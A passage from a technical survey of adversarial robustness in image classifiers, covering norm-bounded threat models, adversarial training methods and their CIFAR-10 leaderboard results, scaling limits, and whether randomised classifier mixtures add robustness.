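Such networks can still do well on the ordinary test set because MNIST digits are unusually uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset. Nearly all pixels start out black or white, so an l_inf change of 0.4 can push only a few of them across a brightness of one half. A network can rely on such a cue and ignore the strokes that people read.

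Choosing a better ε does not solve this in general. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, at an l_2 distance of 19. Random noise with the same l_2 norm is invisible, so any l_2 limit that allows the noise also allows the pineapple. They also prove that building a distance measure that always ranks harmless changes below class-changing ones would be as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could use the measure to classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. The proof applies to perceptual distances as well as norms.

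The evidence of harm comes mostly from MNIST, where networks resist much larger changes than on other datasets. For colour images, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which l_inf changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Both are well above the usual limits. Even at 8/255, however, a few attacked images may become unrecognisable, which would cap the scores on the leaderboard.

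### Is the norm ball a useful target?

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a real system whose attackers must keep their changes imperceptible. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop it or film it from a television screen, because viewers do not mind. A spammer writes the whole message and has no original to stay close to. To make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over, which takes less skill than designing an invisible pattern and also works on human drivers.

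They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Against Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, the attack would need about eight attempts on average after PGD training and about 21 after ordinary training. If attackers can choose their own inputs, a defence that lowers clean accuracy may make a system easier to attack.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in the paper with part of this argument. He points out that it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it, and FGSM finds errors in an undefended network almost every time. He suggests weighting accuracy on clean and attacked inputs by how often attacks are likely to occur. With Mądry and colleagues' figures under 20-step PGD, the adversarially trained network gets more answers right overall than the undefended one once attacks make up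 about 16% of inputs. That calculation assumes every attacker stays within the l_inf limit.

In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the norm ball as a toy problem. Every image within a small ball can take the original's label, so a computer can score millions of attacked images without human labelling. The ball's precise definition also makes exact search and certificates possible. Carlini and colleagues defend norm limits on the grounds that a model which fails within them will also fail outside them. This argument requires only that the limit be small enough to preserve the true class.

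Gilmer and colleagues reply that the hope behind the toy problem has not come true, because the best solutions optimise the norm-bounded score directly and do not carry over to other attacks. Kang and colleagues' results support a more moderate view. Training for small l_inf changes helped against fog, snow and warps, but training for larger ones undid part of the gain. The norm ball is therefore useful for testing methods and exposing weak ones, but a higher score at a fixed ε is poor evidence of security unless the attacker has to stay within that limit.

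## How far adversarial training has come within its norm limit (2019 to 2026)

Adversarial training has made steady progress on CIFAR-10 within the l_inf ball. The table shows entries from the RobustBench leaderboard, evaluated with AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. In a name like WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the network's depth in layers and the second is how many times wider it is than a basic residual network.

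| Year | Training | Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled data | WideResNet-28-10 | real photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | Generated data | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
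| 2023 | Better diffusion data | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | More synthetic data | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network was still first in April 2026. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to a trained network, raised that network's AutoAttack score to 75.28%. An attack that used BPDA to get past the added operation then cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. MeanSparse's two other entries, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, ended up below their original networks in the same way.

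### TRADES

A classifier can fail under attack because it already gets the unaltered image wrong, or because it gets the image right but its decision boundary passes within ε of it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote this as

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The PGD-trained network in the table has a total error of 56.0%, made up of 12.9% natural error and 43.1% boundary error. TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' method, has 15.1% natural error and 31.8% boundary error. Compared with PGD training, TRADES lowered clean accuracy by about two points and boundary error by eleven.

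The method gives each kind of error its own term in the loss. For a network with many classes, the version in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) amounts to

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the norm ball of KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)),

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two such lists agree and grows as they differ. The first term asks for the correct label on the unaltered image. The second asks for the same answer throughout the ball, whatever that answer is. During training, PGD therefore searches for the point where the prediction changes most, not the point with the highest loss.

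Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and the attack changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. The first term is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.192, and multiplying it by β = 5 gives 0.96. Plain PGD training would use only −ln 0.4, or 0.92, with no setting for how much weight to give the unaltered image.

TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57%, which AutoAttack later lowered to 53.08%. TRADES is still nine points above the original PGD network, but its new loss function does not account for all of the difference.

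### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training can make networks less robust on test images, whereas ordinary networks usually improve or hold steady on test images when training continues long after they fit the training set. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell for the rest of the run, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

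They called this robust overfitting. It is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse of catastrophic overfitting, and it also affects networks trained with many attack steps. The table shows test accuracy under PGD for l_inf training, with a norm limit of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Best during training | End of training |
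|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is to use the network saved at its best epoch. With this early stopping, plain PGD training reached 56.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES against the same attack. TRADES had also relied on an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the improvements published since PGD training. On the leaderboard, their early-stopped network scores 53.42% and TRADES scores 53.08%, but their network is twice as wide.

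They chose the best epoch by looking at the test set, which slightly inflates the result. Later work chooses it using images held out from the training set. Smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks, penalties on the weights and two common ways of altering training images did no better than stopping early. Only adding unlabelled images sometimes did better, and only at certain epochs.

### Why robust learning needs more data

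Overfitting suggests a shortage of data, and there was already a theoretical reason to expect one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that even for simple data, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, regardless of the training algorithm or type of model.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each of 3,072 input values follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and with mean 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other. The learner reverses the signs of the examples from the second class, then uses the average of all its examples as the weights of a linear classifier. After one example, the classifier is about 98% accurate, but an attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.1 reduces this to about 1%. After ten examples, accuracy under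 the same attack is above 90%.

With one training example, the learned weights are mostly noise. On an unaltered input, the errors in the weights largely cancel because they are unrelated to the input. But an attack does damage equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so wrong weights add to the damage as much as right ones. More training examples reduce the errors and therefore the damage.

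### Unlabelled and synthetic images

Not all of the extra images need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as Zhang and colleagues did. Whether a prediction stays the same under attack does not depend on the true label, so unlabelled images can improve stability.

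The trainer first fits an ordinary network to the labelled images and uses its predictions as targets for the unlabelled ones. Some of these targets are wrong, but the network then trained on them still learns to keep its predictions stable under small changes to many more images. The 2019 leaderboard entry that used unlabelled images scored more than six points higher than TRADES, with a smaller network and higher clean accuracy.

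From 2021 onwards, generated images served this purpose instead. Several entries use the same network, WideResNet-70-16, so comparing them separates the effect of the data from that of network size, though the training recipes also changed.

| Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
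| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better diffusion model (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Increasing the number of synthetic images from 1 million to 100 million added less than two points of robust accuracy. Using 50 million images from a better generator added another 4.6 points. Network size mattered less. With the same 100 million images, a small ResNet-18 variant reached 58.50% and WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38%. WideResNet-70-16, which has more than seven times as many weights as WideResNet-28-10, reached 66.10%.

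It's strange that the synthetic images help, because the 2023 recipe's diffusion model learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. The usual explanation is image quality, but Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that this is the most important factor. They cite evidence that the synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones, and they found that networks trained on synthetic images concentrate the information used for classification in fewer dimensions.

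### A scaling law with a ceiling

If more data, better data and larger networks all help, one can ask how far they would go together. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. They fitted the loss under attack with

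loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. B and E also depend on image quality, measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. The fitted formula also predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit.

According to the formula, as computation increases, network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate, provided the synthetic images are good. By that standard, the 2023 record-holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of its size, which reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point more. With more computation, they set the record of 73.71%.

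As N and D grow, the first two terms approach zero and only E remains. Even with a perfect generator, E corresponds to an accuracy under attack of about 90%. Approaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat over 10²¹ for the record network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors then available.

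The practical conclusion that nobody will reach 90% by enlarging the 2024 recipe is well supported. The ceiling is much less certain, because it comes from extending a curve across nine powers of ten, to a quality of data that no generator had produced. The fits also covered only one family of networks and one training method.

### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues also examined whether the attacked images themselves could help explain the ceiling. If changes of 8/255 can alter the true class of some CIFAR-10 images, even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on them. AutoAttack had fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

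The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have classified all the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, so the attack had turned the image into a recognisable picture of something else. The rest showed nothing clear. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

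This is good evidence that some images attacked at 8/255 no longer match their labels, but weaker evidence for a limit at 90%. The labellers were three researchers who knew the study's purpose. They also mislabelled some of the originals, which are tiny and sometimes hard to make out. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, which implies that roughly a third of their errors would have occurred without any attack.

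The share of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary networks did. AutoAttack might therefore produce more invalid images against a more robust network, and the two figures near 90% may agree partly by chance.

### Transformers and diffusion features

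One result from outside the WideResNet family is already above the leaderboard's best. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers with TRADES and the 50 million synthetic images used for the 2023 record. Transformers had done badly on small datasets because they overfit. A medium-sized transformer had 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and 73.8% when trained with nine synthetic images for every real one.

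Their largest model, trained for 10,000 epochs, reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2025 (74.94% in another of the paper's tables) and 95.76% on clean images. It was trained on fewer and lower-quality images than Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The leaderboard did not list it in April 2026. Unlike MeanSparse, it is a standard network with no added component that might mislead the attack, so there is less reason to expect a stronger attack to lower its score by much.

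Training length mattered more than model size. After 2,000 epochs, the medium model scored 71.31% and the large one 72.17%. Training the large model for 10,000 epochs raised its score by almost three percentage points. That run processed 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, so it would have taken about 43 hours if an epoch is 50,000 images.

Huang and colleagues instead used the diffusion model's internal features. To remove noise from a picture, such a model has to represent what the picture shows. They gave it a slightly noisy copy of each training image and recorded the activity of its middle layers. They then added a loss term that rewards the classifier for producing similar features on the attacked image. The diffusion model is not needed after training. The table shows results on CIFAR-10.

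| Network | Synthetic images | Clean, before → after | Robust, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2 (a transformer) | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |

The gain is largest without synthetic images and mostly shrinks as more are added, so the diffusion model's features and its images seem to provide some of the same information. Huang and colleagues also tried features from a similar network trained to classify noisy images instead of denoising them. Robust accuracy with 1 million synthetic images fell to 62.62%, lower than with no added term, so noise alone does not explain the benefit.

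Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also change the loss in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*. They build on methods that use "inverse" adversarial examples, which are altered to make the network more confident in the correct class. They found that this confidence often comes from the background, which helps to identify some classes but misleads the network on others. Their method therefore estimates the background's effect for each image and corrects only the harmful part. They report gains in both clean and robust accuracy.

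### The cost in clean accuracy

PGD training and TRADES both lowered clean accuracy, and some researchers came to see this loss as unavoidable. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues were the first to prove this for an artificial dataset, in which one feature predicts the label strongly and many others predict it weakly. Tramèr and Boneh later used the same structure to compare two norms.

If the strong value is right 95% of the time and the weak values together are right 97.7% of the time, the best classifier combines them and is 99.2% accurate. An l_inf attack that makes the weak values look like those of the opposite class lowers this classifier's accuracy to about 10%. A classifier that uses only the strong value is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

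Every classifier faces this conflict. An attacked input from class +1 whose strong value is still correct looks exactly like an unaltered input from class −1 whose strong value is wrong. A classifier that answers +1 is right about the first input and wrong about the second. Since the first case makes up 95% of attacked inputs and the second makes up 5% of unaltered ones, each percentage point of clean error can raise robust accuracy by at most 19 points. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much data it learns from.

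Zhang and colleagues gave a starker example. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that makes no errors without an attack gets every input wrong under one. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack. But the attacker can move every input into a strip where the other label is correct, so the example breaks the rule that an allowed change must preserve the true class. This is less of a problem in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, because the strong value still shows the class.

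Only experiments can show whether photographs resemble either dataset, and on CIFAR-10 most of the early loss of accuracy turned out to come from a lack of data. In the WideResNet-70-16 table, clean accuracy rose by eight points between the first row and the last, while robust accuracy rose by more than thirteen. Wu and colleagues' large transformer is more accurate on unaltered images than the undefended WideResNet on the leaderboard. They also found that raising β in the TRADES loss from 3 to 6 lowered their medium model's clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%.

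However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that for some simple distributions, extra training examples at first widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers. They also worked out whether and when the gap begins to shrink.

Comparing robust models with one undefended WideResNet also understates the remaining loss of accuracy, because ordinary classifiers have improved too. Bunzel compared the robust models on the leaderboard with the best ordinary classifier, which has 99.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust models averaged 93.65%, almost six points less, but that gap reflects differences in architecture as well as robustness. Comparing each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or similar architecture gave an average loss of 7.6 points across the 96 models that could be matched, many of which predate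 the large synthetic datasets.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Progress has been slower on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many images of each. The best entry on its RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026, dating from 2023, had 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy at 8/255. It also uses 50 million synthetic images. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% robust and 82.45% clean accuracy. Bunzel reports an average loss in clean accuracy of 17.5 points with similar architectures, or 14.0 for the ten models with an exact match.

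The usual limit on ImageNet is only 4/255, so scores there are not comparable with those on CIFAR. The 30 models in Bunzel's study averaged 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy, and their clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower than that of the same architectures without adversarial training. Synthetic images also help on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues started from networks already trained on other images and added 4 million generated ones, which raised the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, from 49.40% to 54.34%. Their diffusion features raised it to 56.42%, with 76.30% clean accuracy.

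Results at the scale of the CIFAR-10 record are rare, partly because this training takes so much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much. For small networks, single-step training has become a better substitute for multi-step training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a result within 0.1 points of multi-step training under another strong attack. The same recipe collapsed in half of the runs without its safeguard and in none of the four runs with it.

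Scale without adversarial training also brings some robustness, at least to changes outside the norm ball. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 ImageNet classifiers, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against overlaid shapes, added objects, corruptions and changes of style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in the number of weights with a rate about 13 points lower. The larger models had usually been trained on more data, so these two trends are not independent. None of the attacks followed gradients or kept to a norm limit, so the results provide little evidence about robustness to AutoAttack.

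### The distance from human vision

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric account of why the gap is so hard to close. They consider all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and ask in how many independent directions this set extends. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident that it sees, say, a cat. They then compute

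(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. The result is 1 if the samples vary along a single line, and equals the number of input values if they vary equally in every direction.

The measured dimension was about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the samples from an undefended network. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a short step from a picture of a dog is enough to enter the "cat" region. In a simplified model that replaces the real sets with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises from near zero to the maximum.

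Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, as this account predicts. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had a far higher dimension than that of photographs, and only the few lowest-dimensional classes produced samples that somewhat resembled what people see. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from robust ImageNet models.

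The correlation is only partly an independent test, because a high dimension measured this way partly reflects the same weakness that AutoAttack measures, starting from noise instead of photographs. If a network is easy to fool, a small change is enough to make it confidently classify noise as "cat", so the samples stay almost as varied as the noise they started from. However, the samples do show that a network can resist most changes of 8/255 to real photographs and still be confident about images that no person would recognise.

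## Whether choosing a classifier at random adds robustness (2020 to 2025)

The best adversarially trained networks still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack. Training several networks and picking one at random for each input might add robustness. The game theory that Dhillon and colleagues cited in 2018 did not show that such a mixture does strictly better than a fixed network. From 2020, researchers tried to establish when it does.

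### The game between classifier and attacker

The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker changes each input by at most ε. The attacker wants to raise the adversarial risk, the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong under attack, and the defender wants to lower it.

A mixture is a list of classifiers h_1, …, h_M with probabilities q_1, …, q_M. For each input, the defender draws one classifier and returns its answer. The attacker knows the classifiers and the probabilities, but has to choose the change δ before the draw. The adversarial risk of the mixture is therefore

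the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σ_i q_i · 1{h_i(x + δ) ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker can change an image to fool either of two classifiers, but no single change fools both. The attack would always succeed against one classifier alone, but it succeeds only half the time against a mixture that picks one of the two at random with equal probability. Unlike a mixture, an ensemble that takes a vote always gives the same answer for the same image.

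### An attacker who pays for each change

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied this game for two classes. They gave the attacker a small penalty λ for every input moved, or in another version a penalty proportional to the distance. Without a penalty, the attacker loses nothing by moving inputs that are too far from the decision boundary to cross it. If the two classes form mirror-image bell curves, an unpenalised attacker can push both towards the boundary without changing where the best boundary lies, so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

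When the attacker is penalised for moving inputs, it moves only those that can cross the boundary. After the attack, the strip within ε of the boundary on the positive side contains only negative examples, and the reverse holds on the other side. The defender's best reply is to swap the labels in both strips, but the attacker then has a better attack against the new classifier. Pinot and colleagues proved that no deterministic classifier and attack are each the best reply to the other, so the game has no *pure Nash equilibrium*.

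They also proved that mixing any classifier h_1 with the best reply h_2 lowers the penalised risk, provided that the probability of h_1 is above both λ and 1 − λ. For example, let λ be 0.2 and let the mixture use h_1 with probability 0.9:

- **An input near the boundary.** Against h_1 alone, the attacker moves it across and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Against the mixture, the same move fools h_1 but not h_2, and scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.
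- **An input slightly more than ε away.** The attacker can't fool h_1, but can move the input into the strip where h_2 has swapped the labels. This succeeds 10% of the time and costs 0.2, so it isn't worth doing.

The mixture creates new opportunities for attack, but the penalty for changing an input outweighs what the attacker would gain from them. As λ approaches zero, the required probability of h_1 approaches 1, and without a penalty no mixture meets the condition. The theorem therefore does not cover the usual threat model, in which the attacker can make any change inside the norm ball without penalty.

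Pinot and colleagues nevertheless tested the idea under the usual threat model. Their method, boosted adversarial training, has four steps:

1. Train one network with PGD adversarial training.
2. Attack it on the training images.
3. Train a second network on the attacked images in the ordinary way.
4. Use the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

They attacked the mixture with 100 steps of PGD on the expected loss, which they calculated exactly from the two probabilities instead of estimating it by sampling, as EOT does. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mixture's accuracy under attack was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.83 to 0.80.

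### When the attacker randomises too

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, removed the cost and let both players randomise. They proved that the order of play then makes no difference. The lowest risk the defender can guarantee by choosing a mixture first equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee by choosing a random attack first. The defender can get arbitrarily close to this value, so the game always has at least an approximate equilibrium.

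Their example uses points on a line. Half the inputs belong to class −1 and lie at 0. The other half belong to class +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½. Under attack, either classifier alone misclassifies every input.

Choosing between the two classifiers with a fair coin toss lowers the risk to ¾. The attacker can still fool both on class +1 by moving those inputs to 0, but has to guess whether to move an input that starts at 0 left or right. The attacker should also choose this direction at random, because if every input that starts at 0 moved right, the defender could lower the risk to ½ by always using the classifier that answers +1 only on the left.

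A defender who could use other classifiers would not need to choose at random. For example, a classifier that always answers −1 is wrong on only half of the inputs, whatever the attacker does. The equilibrium is the best the defender can do with the available classifiers, but a deterministic classifier outside that set may do better.

### Attacking a classifier that does not exist

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the robustness gain measured on CIFAR-10 came from using a weak attack. For a mixture of two-class linear classifiers, the gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients. Each PGD step therefore attacks a single averaged classifier, which may be unlike any member of the mixture.

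Suppose an input lies 0.8ε from the boundaries of two equally likely classifiers, and the shortest paths to the two boundaries are 120 degrees apart. A change of length ε along either path fools one classifier. But the expected loss rises fastest in the direction midway between the two paths. A change of length ε in that direction brings the input only 0.5ε closer to each boundary, so it fools neither classifier.

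Better optimisation may not help the attacker. If each classifier's score is the distance to its boundary in units of ε, the expected logistic loss is highest, at 0.55, after the midway change, which fools neither classifier. It is 0.52 after the change that fools one. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same effect in practice. PGD with one random start left a ResNet-20 mixture with 62.80% accuracy, and ten random starts left it with 62.95%, although the extra starts can only raise the expected loss.

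Their own attack, ARC, takes the members in turn:

1. Start with the member that has the highest probability.
2. Approximate that member as linear around the current image, and find its nearest decision boundary.
3. If the boundary is within reach, add enough of the direction towards it to the current change to cross it, then shrink the result to the allowed length.
4. Keep the new change unless it raises the mixture's expected accuracy.
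5. Go on to the next member. For deep networks, repeat the whole cycle in many small steps.

Step 4 counts the members' errors instead of using their losses. For two-class linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that if all members start out correct and an allowed change can fool at least one of them, ARC will fool at least one. They also proved that PGD on the expected loss lacks this guarantee. ARC may still miss the most damaging change, and the proof does not extend to deep networks, so accuracy measured with ARC is also an upper bound on robust accuracy.

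They trained new mixtures by boosted adversarial training and attacked them with both methods. The table gives accuracy under l_inf attack at 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. The ImageNet networks are ResNet-18s and the others are ResNet-20s.

| Dataset | Single network, PGD | Mixture, PGD on expected loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
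| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The mixture appeared at least eleven points more robust than the single network under PGD, but was less robust under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same reversal on CIFAR-10 with all five network designs they tried, under both l_inf and l_2 norms. The comparison slightly favours the single network, because its accuracy was measured with PGD rather than ARC. But when they varied the probability of choosing each network and used ARC throughout, accuracy was highest when the defender always used the first network.

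Simple arithmetic could have exposed the problem. The CIFAR-10 mixture used its first network about 90% of the time. Running PGD on that network alone reduces its accuracy to 45.66%. Even if the second network then classifies every image correctly, the mixture's accuracy is only 0.9 × 45.66% + 10%, or 51.1%. The supposedly stronger attack left the mixture with 61.10%. The 2020 result fails the same check by a smaller margin, if the mixture's first network was as robust as the one it was compared with. Attacking the first network alone would then leave the mixture with at most 0.8 × 42% + 20%, or 53.6%, compared with the reported 55%.

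ARC's 40.71% is close to 0.9 × 45.66%, or 41.1%, which is what the mixture would score if the second network were always wrong. The second network added almost no robustness, and using it a tenth of the time lowered the score by nearly five points.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three ResNet-20s trained by DVERGE, a method meant to stop adversarial examples from transferring between networks in an ensemble. Each network classified about 87% of the others' adversarial examples correctly, so choosing among them at random looked promising. The mixture's accuracy was 43.36% under PGD but only 14.88% under ARC. If at least one network had been right on every image, accuracy would have been at least a third. All three were therefore wrong at once on at least 55% of the images, even though attacks designed for one network rarely transferred to the others.

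### When a mixture beats its members

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly how much a mixture gains over its members. For each input, they compare two quantities:

- the total probability of the members that the attacker could fool with some allowed change, using a different change for each if necessary
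- the largest total probability of members that a single allowed change fools

They call the difference the *matching penny gap*, after a game in which one player tries to guess which side of a coin the other has chosen. The first quantity, averaged over the data, is the average risk of the members. The second is the risk of the mixture. It follows that

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average gap.

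A mixture therefore beats its best member only if the gap more than makes up for the weaker members' higher risk. Boosted adversarial training was unlikely to achieve this. The second network in the CIFAR-10 mixture above had no adversarial training of its own. If the attacker can fool it on every image, the members' average risk is 0.9 × 54.34% + 10%, or 58.9%. The gap can be at most 0.1 on the 54.34% of images where the first network is vulnerable, and zero elsewhere, so it lowers the risk by at most 5.4 points. Even if no change to an image fooled both networks, the mixture's accuracy could be at most 46.5%, less than a point above that of the first network alone.

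Other sets of classifiers give very different results. If all the decision boundaries are parallel, a change that crosses the furthest reachable boundary also crosses the nearer ones, so the gap is zero and a mixture never helps. The opposite extreme is the set of all linear classifiers whose boundaries lie exactly ε from a single input, one for each direction. The attacker can fool any one of them, but no allowed change fools two at once. Each classifier therefore has a risk of 1, while the mixture that picks among them uniformly at random has a risk of 0.

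In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) also studied the limits of mixtures and when they are useful, and proposed a training method called BARRE. Any such method has to make a mixture's classifiers fail on different changes to the input without making each classifier much less robust.

### With two classes, a fixed rule does as well

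In the example with a boundary in every direction, a classifier that always gave the input's label would also have had a risk of 0. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved more generally that, in any problem with two classes, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one with an equal or lower adversarial risk.

For input x, the randomised classifier outputs 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that outputs 1 when p(x) is above t and 0 otherwise. The proof compares the randomised classifier with the average of these threshold classifiers.

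Take an input of class 0, and suppose that the highest value of p within distance ε of it is 0.3. The attacker can then fool the randomised classifier 30% of the time. The same point fools every threshold classifier with t below 0.3, and no allowed change fools the others. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average error is again 30%. The argument for class 1 is the same, with the lowest value of p in place of the highest. Averaged over all thresholds, the risk is no higher than that of the randomised classifier, so at least one threshold must do at least as well. (If p jumps between infinitely many values, the average can be lower, which only helps the deterministic side.)

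For example, the coin toss of Meunier and colleagues outputs +1 with probability ½ in the two outer regions and never in the middle. A threshold below ½ on this probability gives a classifier that outputs +1 in both outer regions and has a risk of 1. A threshold of ½ or more gives a classifier that always outputs −1 and has a risk of ½. The two risks average ¾, which is the risk of the coin toss, so the second classifier improves on it.

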